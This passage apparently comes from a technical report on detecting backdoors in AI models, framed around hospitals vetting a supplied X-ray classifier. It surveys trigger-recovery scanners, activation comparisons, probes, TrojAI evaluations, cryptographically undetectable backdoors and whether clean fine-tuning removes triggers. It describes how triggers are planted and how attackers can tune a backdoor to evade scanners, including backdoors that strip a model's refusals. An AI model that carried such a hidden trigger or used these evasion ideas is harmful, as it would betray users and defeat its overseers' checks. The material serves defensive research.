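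*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* uses an even simpler measure, which captures how much the size of an adapter's changes varies from one part of the base model to another. This measure separated clean from backdoored adapters perfectly in the main experiment, but its threshold had to be reset for each base model. A second detector, which ran the adapters on test prompts and examined their behaviour, worked across different model sizes and families without adjustment. A consortium that receives adapters for several base models could therefore reuse the behavioural test more easily.

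*Supply Chain Risk from Backdoored LoRA Models* (16 November 2026), from the security company CrowdStrike, presents a two-stage approach to finding backdoored LoRA models before deployment.

### Making a language model reveal its trigger

Microsoft's four-step scanner for language models, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, looks for triggers in training text the model has memorised instead of searching the whole vocabulary. Language models tend to memorise some of their training text, and a model that has memorised poisoned examples may reproduce them, including the trigger. The scanner needs the model's files and enough computing power to run the model, but no training, no clean version of the model for comparison and no prior knowledge of the trigger.

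**Leakage.** The defender gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue. With no question to answer, the model often produces text resembling its fine-tuning data. The defender repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to get varied text. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on 12 backdoored versions of one model. The output matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones, and the training examples it matched most often all contained the trigger.

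**Motif discovery.** The 510 texts are still too much to test piece by piece, so the scanner groups similar texts and looks for short strings that recur within a group, as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. It keeps strings that occur in at least a third of a group's texts, joins those that overlap, and passes on the ones from the largest group.

**Trigger reconstruction.** The scanner cuts these strings into candidates of 2, 5 or 10 tokens. It places each candidate *x* in front of ordinary prompts *p* from a set *P* and computes a loss, which should be low if the candidate contains the trigger:

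$$
L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\bigl[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\bigr]
$$

The factors γ, δ and ζ weight three signs of an active backdoor. The attention term, *L*<sub>attn</sub>, is the average attention from the prompt to the candidate. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens drew mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt drew very little on them. The term is therefore low when the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

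The entropy term, *L*<sub>ent</sub>, measures how uncertain the model is about its next tokens. It is close to zero when the model is about to recite the attacker's sentence. Some harmless strings also lower entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so extra penalties rule these out.

For the divergence term, *L*<sub>div</sub>, the scanner first records the model's normal answer to the prompt. It then computes how probable that same answer is with the candidate in front:

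$$
L_{\text{div}}(x,p) = \frac{1}{S \log |V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S} \log p_t(b_t)
$$

The normal answer consists of the tokens *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>S</sub>, *p*<sub>t</sub>(*b*<sub>t</sub>) is the probability of token *b*<sub>t</sub> after the candidate, and |*V*| is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the term is about −0.07 if a harmless candidate leaves each normal token with a probability of 0.5. If a trigger reduces that probability to 0.0001, the term is about −0.89.

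To classify a model, the scanner keeps the ten candidate triggers with the lowest loss and compares the model's answers with and without each one. For backdoors that produce a fixed text, it checks whether a candidate makes the answers to 24 different questions much more alike. For backdoors that produce insecure code, a code-analysis tool counts vulnerabilities, and the scanner flags the model if a candidate more than doubles their rate.

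This last step limits the claim that the defender needs no knowledge of the attacker's goal. The first three steps make few assumptions about the goal, but the last step needed a separate test for each of the two kinds of behaviour. To catch an agent that leaks a user's commands, somebody would first have to think of that behaviour and write a test for it. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that other scoring functions are possible.

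### How well Microsoft's scanner worked

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had a fixed-output backdoor and 5 of the 6 that had an insecure-code backdoor. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights. Some had undergone full fine-tuning, and others had their backdoors added through LoRA. Bullwinkel and colleagues made 45 of the 47 backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two.

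The test included only 13 clean models, and the scanner flagged none of them. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still get the same result about a quarter of the time. The test rules out a very high false-alarm rate, but a company that scans thousands of models would need a far more precise estimate.

In the five fixed-output models that the scanner missed, either motif discovery failed to isolate the trigger or the trigger did not reach the final ten candidates. The scanner also missed one insecure-code model because the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In another insecure-code model, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Finding such a string is enough for a defender who only has to decide whether to accept the model.

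Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other detectors on their fixed-output models. BAIT (Shen and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the attacker's output instead of the trigger. Within a fixed output, each token strongly predicts the next, so BAIT tries possible starting tokens and looks for unusually predictable continuations. A second language model then judges whether the text is suspicious. ICLScan (Pang and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that a backdoored model picks up a new, dummy backdoor from examples in a prompt more readily than a clean model does. The defender has to know what behaviour to put in those examples.

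| Model family (number of backdoored models) | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini (12) | 100% | 92.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (12) | 83.3% | 76.9% | 41.6% |
| Distill-Qwen-1.5B (6) | 66.7% | 42.8% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-270m (6) | 83.3% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 66.7% |

Microsoft's scanner had the highest rate in every row, even though ICLScan received the attacker's exact output in its prompts. The scanner's lead over BAIT is small for the two larger groups, and the BAIT figures don't quite fit the number of models. For example, no whole number out of 12 gives 92.3%. The comparison comes from the scanner's own developers, who tested all three methods on models they had mostly built themselves. It is stronger evidence that the scanner outperforms ICLScan on this kind of backdoor than that it outperforms BAIT.

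All of these results concern fixed triggers. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that a trigger can depend on context, and that an attacker could train a model to respond only to the exact trigger. Such training would make the scanner less effective, because it often recovers only part of a trigger and relies on that part being enough to activate the backdoor.

### When the trigger is a topic

A backdoor may respond to a subject or an attitude that people can express in many ways. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, built a model that replies with a villain's quotation when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. An ordinary question about the books does not activate the backdoor. They let the model generate 512 short texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. It was a question about why the fourth book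 is called "Goblet of Fire", which would not have activated the backdoor.

This tests only the leakage step, not Microsoft's full scanner, which uses many different generation settings. The later steps would probably struggle too, because motif discovery depends on repeated strings and users can express an obsession without repeating any particular phrase.

The alternative that Haselhorst and colleagues propose starts with a second model, the anchor, which the defender believes to be clean. The defender fine-tunes the anchor until its activations, the numbers inside the model as it processes a text, match those of the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts:

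$$
\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{l} \bigl\lVert h^{\text{anchor}}_{l}(x;\theta) - h^{\text{suspect}}_{l}(x) \bigr\rVert^2
$$

Here *h*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) stands for the activations at layer *l* after the last token of prompt *x*, and θ for the anchor's weights; the suspect's weights stay fixed. Ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the anchor learns to imitate the suspect's normal processing but not its hidden rule. The defender then runs both models on a separate, broad set of prompts and ranks them by how much the two models' activations still differ. Large differences show which subjects the suspect processes unusually.

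Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts on everyday subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about the books scored about 6 standard deviations above the average group, and a group about obsession with a fictional series scored nearly 3 above it. Neither group would have activated the backdoor. Another model promoted a political position only when the user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Separate groups related to each condition ranked at the top, so an auditor could have worked out the combination.

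The method gave a signal for all eight backdoored models in the study. Two of them had arbitrary strings as triggers, which no broad set of prompts will contain or closely resemble. The ranking did not reveal the strings, but it put requests for help with bombs and cyberattacks at the top. That was a useful clue because the backdoor was meant to stop the model from refusing such requests. However, any two models that learned to refuse separately will normally differ somewhat on these requests, and Haselhorst and colleagues have no formal way to distinguish that difference from tampering.

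The broad set of prompts was not entirely neutral, because the researchers asked for a few groups close to the triggers. They reasoned that a large collection of real prompts would contain such groups. The language model that wrote the prompts was not told about any backdoors. A defender with a narrower collection might have no prompts close to the trigger. All the models tested had between 7 and 9 billion weights, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

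The results depend heavily on the choice of anchor. In two tests, Haselhorst and colleagues replaced an anchor from the suspect model's own family with one from another developer, and the scores fell from roughly 0.75 to between 0.39 and 0.48. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.28. The base model named in the supplier's records is the obvious anchor, but if it already contained the backdoor, the two models may respond to the trigger in the same way and the difference between them could disappear.

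An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the anchor's. When Haselhorst and colleagues tried this on the Harry Potter model, hiding the backdoor also weakened it. At the strongest setting, the relevant group fell from first place to 86th, but the backdoor responded to only 13% of its triggers. At a weaker setting, it responded to 43% and the group still ranked ninth. These results are encouraging, but they come from one backdoor, and 13% may be enough for some attackers because, as Reese and colleagues point out, a low success rate can suffice when the trigger appears many times.

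### Probes that recognise a known trigger

A linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the activations at one layer, can also show whether a backdoor is active at a particular moment. Reese and colleagues describe a TrojAI experiment with 40 language models, some with several backdoors, all of which responded to fixed phrases with fixed outputs. For each backdoor, the researchers ran the model on texts with and without the trigger and recorded the activations at the last token. They then subtracted the average activations when the backdoor was inactive from the average when it was active. Activations that lie far along the resulting direction suggest that the backdoor is active.

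The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. The average was 0.998 for backdoors trained with the attacker's output immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 for those where the output could come anywhere later in the text. The signal is probably clearer in the first case because the model is about to produce the output when the probe reads its activations. Most probes reached full performance by the fourth of 32 layers. The averages are slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer for each backdoor after seeing the test results.

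To check whether the probe had merely learned to detect the last word of the trigger, the researchers also ended some of the clean texts with that word, which would have made such a probe fail. The average score stayed the same.

None of this helps the hospitals find an unknown trigger, because they can't compute one of the two averages without examples of triggered inputs. Haselhorst and colleagues mention earlier work that trained probes on generic contrasting prompts instead, but even these probes can't detect the backdoor until an input activates it. Probes are therefore more useful after another method has recovered a likely trigger, or as a monitor while the model is in use.

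More elaborate tools have the same limitation. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into many separate features, only a few of which are active at a time. The models tested had a harmless backdoor that switched the output from English to French or German. Individual features separated triggered from ordinary prompts almost perfectly, but the researchers had used the known triggers to select them. Many of these features were also poor targets for repair, because switching them off rarely stopped the change of language. When TrojAI tested sparse autoencoders on a question-answering model, researchers who knew the trigger word still could not identify a feature that belonged to the backdoor.

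### Which scan fits which case

For the X-ray classifier, the hospitals could start with trigger inversion, since they have clean images and only two classes to search. Weight analysis becomes practical if they can obtain or train enough comparable models. If they also adopt a language model to draft reports, Microsoft's scanner and activation-matched fine-tuning would complement each other, because the scanner depends on a repeated string and the fine-tuning works best when the trigger has a recognisable subject.

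| Method | Access | Reference data | Main cost | Backdoors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger inversion (Neural Cleanse) | Weights and gradients | Clean inputs; trusted models too if there are only two classes | One search per class | Small patterns that push many kinds of input into one class |
| Weight analysis | Weights only | Many clean and backdoored models; the original base model helps | Building the collection | Kinds similar to those in the collection, mainly in smaller models |
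| Adapter weight analysis | Adapter weights only | Clean and poisoned adapters, usually for the same base model | Building the collection | Backdoors added through an adapter |
| Microsoft's scanner | Weights, attention and output probabilities | A few ordinary questions | 510 generated texts and tests of each candidate | Memorised, fixed text triggers whose effect the final test can measure |
| BAIT | Output probabilities | None, but a second language model as judge | Grows with the vocabulary | Fixed outputs |
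| ICLScan | Prompts and answers | Examples of the suspected behaviour | A limited number of prompts | Behaviour that the defender can specify |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations | A clean, closely related model and broad sets of ordinary prompts | One fine-tuning run per suspect | Triggers with a recognisable subject; indirect clues for some others |
| Activation probe | Activations | Inputs with and without the trigger | Very low | Triggers that the defender already knows |

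## How much a clean scan proves

If the hospitals scan a supplied model and find nothing, the model is less likely to have a backdoor than before the scan. How much less likely depends on how common backdoors are, how often the scanner detects them and how often it flags a clean model by mistake. Nobody knows how common backdoors are, and the scanner's error rates come from experiments that may not resemble the hospitals' case.

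### From a scan result to a probability

Microsoft's scanner for language models found 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors (88%) and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 20.6%, because a scanner with that rate would still pass 13 clean models in a row about 5% of the time (0.794^13 ≈ 0.05).

Now assume that 1% of models have a backdoor. This figure is invented, but it allows a calculation for 10,000 models, using the upper bound as the false-alarm rate:

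| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Clean models | 2,038 | 7,862 | 9,900 |

Only 88 of the 2,126 flagged models (about 4%) have a backdoor. Of the 7,874 models that pass, 12 have one (about 0.15%). If the false-alarm rate were 1%, the scanner would flag only 99 clean models, and about 47% of flagged models would have a backdoor.

The general rule is Bayes' theorem. With π for the share of models that have a backdoor, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate, the two probabilities are:

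$$
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}
\qquad
P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{\pi (1-d)}{\pi (1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}
$$

The results for three values of π, all with a detection rate of 88%, are:

| Backdoored before the scan | Flagged, *f* = 20.6% | Flagged, *f* = 1% | Passed, *f* = 20.6% | Passed, *f* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 8% | 0.015% | 0.012% |
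| 1% | 4% | 47% | 0.15% | 0.12% |
| 10% | 32% | 91% | 1.7% | 1.3% |

How much a pass proves depends mainly on the scanner's detection rate. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal for interpreting a flag but hardly at all for interpreting a pass. If the scanner detects 88% of backdoors, a pass divides the odds of a backdoor by about seven or eight. If it detects only 30% of the kind of backdoor that the supplier's model might contain, a pass lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.7% at best, so the hospitals learn very little.

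The detection rate and the false-alarm rate both need larger tests. With 36 detections in 41 models, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 74% to 95%. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1% would require scanning 299 clean models without a single flag.

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a different scanner, which needs no reference model, on three backdoored and five clean models. The scanner labelled the three "backdoored" and all five clean ones "suspicious", so a buyer who rejected every flagged model would have had none left to use. During development, it had also raised a false alarm over a harmless tutorial on base64, a common way of writing data as text. The paper cautions that such small tests cannot establish a false-alarm rate.

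### Why laboratory detection rates may not carry over

The 88% figure is weak evidence about other triggers, because Bullwinkel and colleagues gave the same trigger and the same output sentence to all 39 of the fixed-output models they trained themselves.

An attacker can also make a backdoor harder to find without changing the trigger. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how strongly they trained the backdoor into a small text classifier. They made 18 comparisons, using two datasets, three kinds of trigger and three detectors. Two detectors used trigger inversion and the third used weight statistics. On a standard set of 140 models, the three had caught 69% to 81% of the backdoored ones.

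Weaker training and stronger training each made the backdoor harder to detect than ordinary training did in 12 of the 18 comparisons. In the most extreme case, the weight-based detector's accuracy on backdoored hate-speech classifiers fell from 100% to 0%, even though the backdoors still worked.

Scans can miss a trigger for different reasons after weak and strong training. After weak training, the trigger works well enough for the attacker, but the model gives the attacker's answer with lower confidence, so a search that reaches the trigger may not flag it. After strong training, only the exact trigger works, so the gradient at nearby patterns no longer leads the search towards it. Strong training also moves the weights further from their original values, and the weight-based detector had not been trained on models like these.

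Yan and colleagues tested only one small model, so their results may not hold for larger ones. The researchers suggest including backdoors of different strengths when building a detector. The hospitals could check a scanner in a similar way, by planting harmless backdoors of several strengths in copies of the laboratory's model and counting how many the scanner finds. This would give a detection rate for their own architecture and images, but only for the triggers they had thought of.

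Some poisoned models have no trigger to find. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test of a released scanner that, like Microsoft's, looks for triggers in text generated with 510 different settings. The test included 18 models that poisoned data had biased on particular tasks, without any explicit trigger. Fragments of the biased content appeared in the text from all 18, but the scanner flagged none of the models. They had no backdoor by the definition used here, so the scanner did not strictly make a mistake, but its result did not mean they were safe.

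The same researchers scanned two models whose triggers had a 100% attack success rate, and the scanner extracted neither trigger. The scanner depends on models memorising their prompts, and the training method probably did little to make these two do so.

A scanner can also become less reliable when the task changes. BAIT, the detector that looks for unusually predictable output, missed backdoors and raised false alarms on models that write code, according to *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026). Code follows strict patterns, so a clean model's next token is often easy to predict too.

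A backdoor can also depend on the software around the model, as with the one that Syros and colleagues tied to one coding program. Matsuoka's *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that a trigger can be the name of a tool, a set of permissions or something that builds up over several turns of conversation, so a test in a chat window cannot certify a model for use in an agent. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues built image classifiers that gave different answers to the same picture on different graphics processors, so the hospitals should run their tests on the hardware they will use.

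### TrojAI's blind tests

The US programme TrojAI is the largest independent check on detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) trained the models, and outside research teams built the detectors. For each round, NIST released a training set of clean and backdoored models and withheld a test set and a holdout set. The teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran on its own machines without network access.

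Reese and colleagues explain that sending the test models to the teams would have been simpler, but NIST didn't do so because people might have inspected the models by hand, and the programme's aim was to find out what automated tools could do. NIST produced 19,264 models over the whole programme, from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion weights.

About half of these models had backdoors, and flags are much more reliable when backdoors are common. With the 88% detection rate and 20.6% false-alarm rate used above, a flag would be right 81% of the time in a collection like TrojAI's, compared with 4% when only one model in a hundred has a backdoor.

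The detectors often learned the peculiarities of the models they were trained on. In the image round of February 2021, one team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the public training set but poorly on both hidden sets. Its next submission did worse on the training set but well enough on the hidden sets to reach the round's target, so anyone who saw only the public results would have picked one of the earlier, weaker versions.

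A detector that succeeded in one round did not always succeed in another. When the evaluators ran detectors from each of three image rounds on the models from the other two, one team's detector did well in its own round and poorly in both of the others. Some teams produced detectors that worked more broadly as the programme went on. All three rounds involved image classification, so the change between them was fairly mild compared with moving from traffic signs to X-rays.

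A later analysis found that many detectors still worked well when the model's architecture or data source changed, but were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the length of training, the model's accuracy and the kind of trigger. This agrees with what Yan and colleagues found. It is a problem for buyers because the supplier controls all of these properties, and a dishonest one could choose them to make a trigger harder to detect.

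The evaluators also tested whether detectors could find backdoors that work only some of the time. NIST had left models with such backdoors out of the official sets because their attack success rates were too low. In a question-answering round, the official backdoored models had to score above 0.75 on a measure of how well the trigger produced the attacker's answer. Most of the excluded models scored between 0.1 and 0.4. Detectors did almost as well on these weaker models, with a median loss in ROC-AUC of less than 0.05.

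In a round with larger language models, four teams' detectors had perfect scores on the official test set, where every trigger worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the detectors on 12 models with weaker backdoors. The results varied widely, and the worst detector's performance was close to guessing.

The question-answering result rests on more evidence, since its official test set had 240 models and the comparison covered every submission. The official test set for the larger language models had only 12. The four detectors chosen for their perfect scores on that set may have been partly lucky, so some decline on new models would be normal. Even so, a perfect score on the small test did not guarantee a good score on the next one.

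Using several detectors helped. Combinations of detectors from different teams did better than combinations from a single team, probably because different methods make different mistakes. However, the combinations varied in how well they performed on the holdout sets.

### Triggers that nobody planted

Detectors can also make the same mistakes. TrojAI's evaluators looked for clean models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misjudged. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of all clean models. If ten detectors each independently flagged a random 10% of clean models, five or more would flag the same clean model only about 0.2% of the time. So the detectors' errors were not independent, and a second or third scanner that flags the same model adds less evidence than it seems to.

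Trigger inversion might find a natural trojan, which is a trigger the model learned from ordinary data without anyone tampering with it. Suppose most of the laboratory's urgent X-rays came from portable machines, which print a small letter in the corner of the picture. The model might learn to associate the letter with urgency, and covering it up could then change the answer from "urgent" to "routine".

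To see how common such patterns were, the evaluators searched traffic-sign classifiers from one round for small patches that caused a consistent error. They found very effective small patches on the signs mainly in backdoored models. When one of these patches worked on a class that had a planted trigger, it produced the same wrong class as the trigger 73% of the time, so the search had often rediscovered the backdoor. After the evaluators excluded these matches, the remaining patches worked about equally well in clean and backdoored models.

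A patch that works on nearly every image is much stronger evidence of a backdoor than one that works occasionally. But patch success rates on clean and backdoored models overlap, so no threshold separates the two perfectly.

The misjudged clean models also tended to have received more adversarial training, in which developers train a model on deliberately altered images so that such alterations are less likely to cause errors. A supplier who takes this precaution may therefore be more likely to be falsely accused. The pattern did not appear in every round, and the evaluators did not establish that adversarial training caused the misjudgements. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same dataset out of a possible 11, which suggests that unfamiliar data can also lead detectors to misjudge clean models.

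A natural trigger is still a fault, because a model that fails to detect a collapsed lung when a letter is missing endangers patients whether or not anyone planted the trigger. The hospitals should fix or reject such a model, but not accuse the laboratory of sabotage on this evidence alone.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better detectors could reduce many of these errors, but Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are undetectable if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold.

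Their definition compares an honest training procedure, which produces a classifier *h*, with a dishonest one, which produces a classifier *h̃* and a secret key. Anyone with the key can take any input and change it slightly so that *h̃* gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *D* behaves almost identically on the two classifiers:

$$
\bigl|\Pr[D(h) = \text{“backdoored”}] - \Pr[D(\tilde h) = \text{“backdoored”}]\bigr| \le \varepsilon
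$$

Here ε is negligible, meaning it shrinks extremely fast as the secret key gets longer. A test is efficient if its running time stays manageable as the model grows. Any efficient test flags backdoored models at practically the same rate as clean ones, so its ROC-AUC is about 0.5. A test with unlimited computing power might do better, but nobody could run it.

**Query access.** One of the two main results concerns a tester who can only send inputs and read outputs. It uses a digital signature, which only the holder of a private key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The supplier builds the public check into the classifier:

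$$
\tilde h(x) =
\begin{cases}
-h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature} \\
h(x) & \text{otherwise}
\end{cases}
$$

The two classes are written as 1 and −1, so the minus sign swaps them. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model to approve loans. The signature can be hidden in tiny changes to an application, such as the last digits of the amount requested. The company could then sell approvals to people the bank would have refused.

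The bank could catch the company with test applications only if it submitted one with a valid signature, which would mean forging the signature. Without the private key, the bank cannot find even one application on which the two classifiers disagree. Seeing some successful applications would not help it produce another. The supplier can add this kind of backdoor to any classifier without access to the training data.

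The hospitals hold the weights, so they have more than query access. Someone who studied the network might notice a part that checks signatures, and this result does not protect the attacker from that.

The other result covers a tester who sees the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain simple models. Their first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and only the last layer learns. The dishonest supplier follows the training procedure exactly, except that it chooses the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden pattern but look random to anyone who does not know the secret.

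Goldwasser and colleagues proved that certain backdoors can't be detected efficiently in two kinds of model, assuming that two problems are as hard as cryptographers or computer scientists believe. The first kind uses random Fourier features, a method that turns inputs into random waves, and the proof relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The second kind is a network with one hidden layer of random weights, and the proof relies on the problem of finding a small, densely connected group of points hidden among many randomly connected ones. In each case, an efficient detector for the backdoor would also solve the hard problem.

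The hospitals' X-ray classifier is a deep network in which training changes every layer, so the full-access proof does not apply to it. Goldwasser and colleagues describe that result as a proof of concept and leave other training methods as an open question. They also suspect that attackers who poison the training data leave detectable traces. Detectors often find backdoors in laboratory tests, which fits this suspicion because most of those backdoors come from poisoned data.

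If its assumptions hold, the theorem rules out a scanner that finds every possible backdoor in every possible model, so no efficient test can support a supplier's certificate that a model is free of all backdoors. The same reasoning applies to certificates of robustness. For any training method that makes classifiers immune to small input changes, an undetectable backdoor would give a classifier that looks just as robust but can be fooled on every input.

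Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues extended the full-access result to a much wider range of networks in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They showed that a supplier can hide a backdoor by first obfuscating the network, which means rewriting it so that nobody can learn how it works from its weights and structure. This requires a powerful form of obfuscation that still takes far too much computation to use on real models. A consortium can also refuse a model that the supplier has deliberately made unreadable.

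### Making a backdoor harmless without finding it

Even if detection fails, a defender may be able to stop a backdoor from working. One of several methods Goldwasser and colleagues discuss is for the supplier to prove cryptographically that it followed the agreed training procedure. Their full-access backdoors hide in the random numbers used in training, so the supplier must not choose those numbers alone. Several parties can generate them together, and the numbers will be random as long as at least one party is honest.

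Ten hospitals would be well suited to requiring proof that training was correct, but only if they commissioned a new model, because the laboratory has already trained the one on offer. Producing the proof also takes much more computation than training itself. The method works only when the customer has specified the whole training procedure, so it does not help a customer who is paying for the supplier's expertise as well as its computers.

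Another option is to add random noise to several copies of each input and combine the model's answers. This can mask a trigger that consists of tiny changes, but the defender has to know roughly how large those changes are, and an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger ones. Enough noise to mask a large trigger may make the model useless on ordinary X-rays.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove that a defender can sometimes remove the effect of a backdoor without detecting it, even with only query access. The defender avoids asking the model about the suspicious input directly. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, and a backdoored model answers 0 instead of 21 when the input is 7. The defender picks a random number, say 5, and asks about 12 (7 + 5) and 5. The model answers 36 and 15, and the difference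 is 21, the correct answer for 7.

The attacker cannot prevent this because the defender chooses the questions at random, and a model that is accurate on nearly all inputs will usually answer them correctly. The defender can repeat the procedure with new random numbers to guard against an unlucky choice.

The method works only if the true answers follow a known mathematical pattern, such as a linear function or a polynomial. No such pattern connects the X-ray of a collapsed lung to two random pictures. The result shows that a backdoor can sometimes be stopped even if it cannot be detected, but for now the hospitals cannot use the method.

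### Whether the defender must know the attacker's aim

In a post on the online forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue, without using cryptography, that nobody can defend against a good backdoor unless they know what the attacker wants it to do. By "good" they mean one that leaves the model's abilities and ordinary behaviour intact, since an ordinary audit would catch any other kind.

They argue that models are full of things that resemble backdoors. For example, if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a question, a language model switches to Spanish. The phrase changes the model's behaviour, as a trigger does, but it is harmless. A scanner that looks for arbitrary triggers will find many such phrases. They also argue that a good backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears, so a defender who does not know what to look for cannot find it.

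Their experiments support the concern about false alarms. They planted backdoors in models with 1 to 70 billion weights, some of which made the models stop refusing harmful requests, and tried thousands of candidate strings on each model. The planted trigger often worked very well, but so did many other strings, because the poisoning had made the models generally easier to manipulate. In one model, the planted trigger ranked only in the middle of the candidates.

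The search was hard even when the backdoor's aim was known. A standard method for optimising prompts found strings that overcame the models' refusals, but it never recovered the planted trigger. A more elaborate method, which also measured how strongly each token disturbed the weights involved in refusing, recovered it 42% of the time. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark of roughly 800 language models backdoored for four different aims, also assumes that detection depends on what the defender has to work with.

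The claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace is less convincing. Microsoft's scanner and the activation comparison by Haselhorst and colleagues both detected signs of backdoors without being given the trigger. Hughes and colleagues themselves report that it was easy to tell something about their models was "weird". On one truthfulness test, for example, accuracy changed by between −7.5 and +10 percentage points.

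Hughes and colleagues could reply that these backdoors were crude and that a competent attacker would avoid such side effects. The objection is fair, and the cryptographic results show that traceless backdoors can exist in at least some models. But nobody has yet observed such an attacker, and a scanner is still worth running even if it catches only careless ones.

Detecting a hidden rule and judging whether it is harmful are separate tasks, and distinguishing them resolves much of the disagreement. A defender can find unusual behaviour without knowing the attacker's aim, but needs some idea of what counts as harm to decide what to do about it. Microsoft's scanner separates the tasks by running a general search first and then testing for specific kinds of behaviour.

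An attacker can have only two aims with the X-ray classifier, and the hospitals can search for both. A language model that drafts reports could leave out a finding, invent one, recommend a particular drug or reveal a patient's details, and no list of such harms is complete. The hospitals would have to choose the harms that matter most, test for each one and record which they tested, so that nobody later assumes the tests covered every harm.

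## Whether fine-tuning on clean data removes the trigger

The hospitals already plan to train the laboratory's model further on their own X-rays. If that training also removed a hidden trigger, failing to detect it would matter much less. In experiments, clean fine-tuning cut attack success to zero in some models and left it at 100% in others. The reasons are easier to see when one hospital trains alone than when several parties train over repeated rounds.

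### A linear model that keeps its trigger

Suppose a very simple X-ray model computes a score:

$$
s = w\,x + v\,t
$$

Here *x* measures the signs of disease, and *t* is 1 if the attacker's mark is in the picture and 0 otherwise. A positive score means "urgent" and a negative one means "routine". With *w* = 1 and *v* = −6, an urgent X-ray with *x* = 3 scores 3 without the mark and −3 with it.

Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss (the model's error) would change if that weight changed. The gradient for the trigger's weight is:

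$$
\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial v} = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s}\; t
$$

In clean data *t* is always 0, so this gradient is zero on every X-ray, no matter how wrong the model's answer is or how many clean images the dataset contains.

The only thing that still affects *v* is weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With a learning rate of 0.00001 and a weight decay of 0.01, each step multiplies *v* by 1 − 0.0000001. After 10,000 steps, the fraction left is:

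$$
(1 - 10^{-7})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.999
$$

The trigger's weight has gone from −6 to about −5.994. Halving it would take almost 7 million steps.

Fine-tuning can still stop the trigger from working in some cases without changing *v*. If training raises *w* from 1 to 2.5, the same urgent X-ray scores 7.5 without the mark and 1.5 with it, so the model gives the right answer both times. The mark still lowers the score by 6 points, but the signs of disease outweigh it. If those signs are fainter, with *x* = 1, the marked X-ray scores −3.5 and the model still calls it "routine".

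### Why deep networks sometimes forget

In a deep network, the trigger usually shares its weights with other features. A neuron that responds to the mark may also respond to the edges of ribs, and clean training adjusts that neuron to detect ribs better. As a side effect, the neuron may respond less to the mark, or its signal may no longer lead later layers to the output "routine". This is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier.

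Whether a clean training step weakens or strengthens the backdoor depends on how the two tasks' gradients relate. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one step as:

$$
L_{\text{bd}}(\theta') \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{\text{bd}} \cdot G_{\text{cl}}
$$

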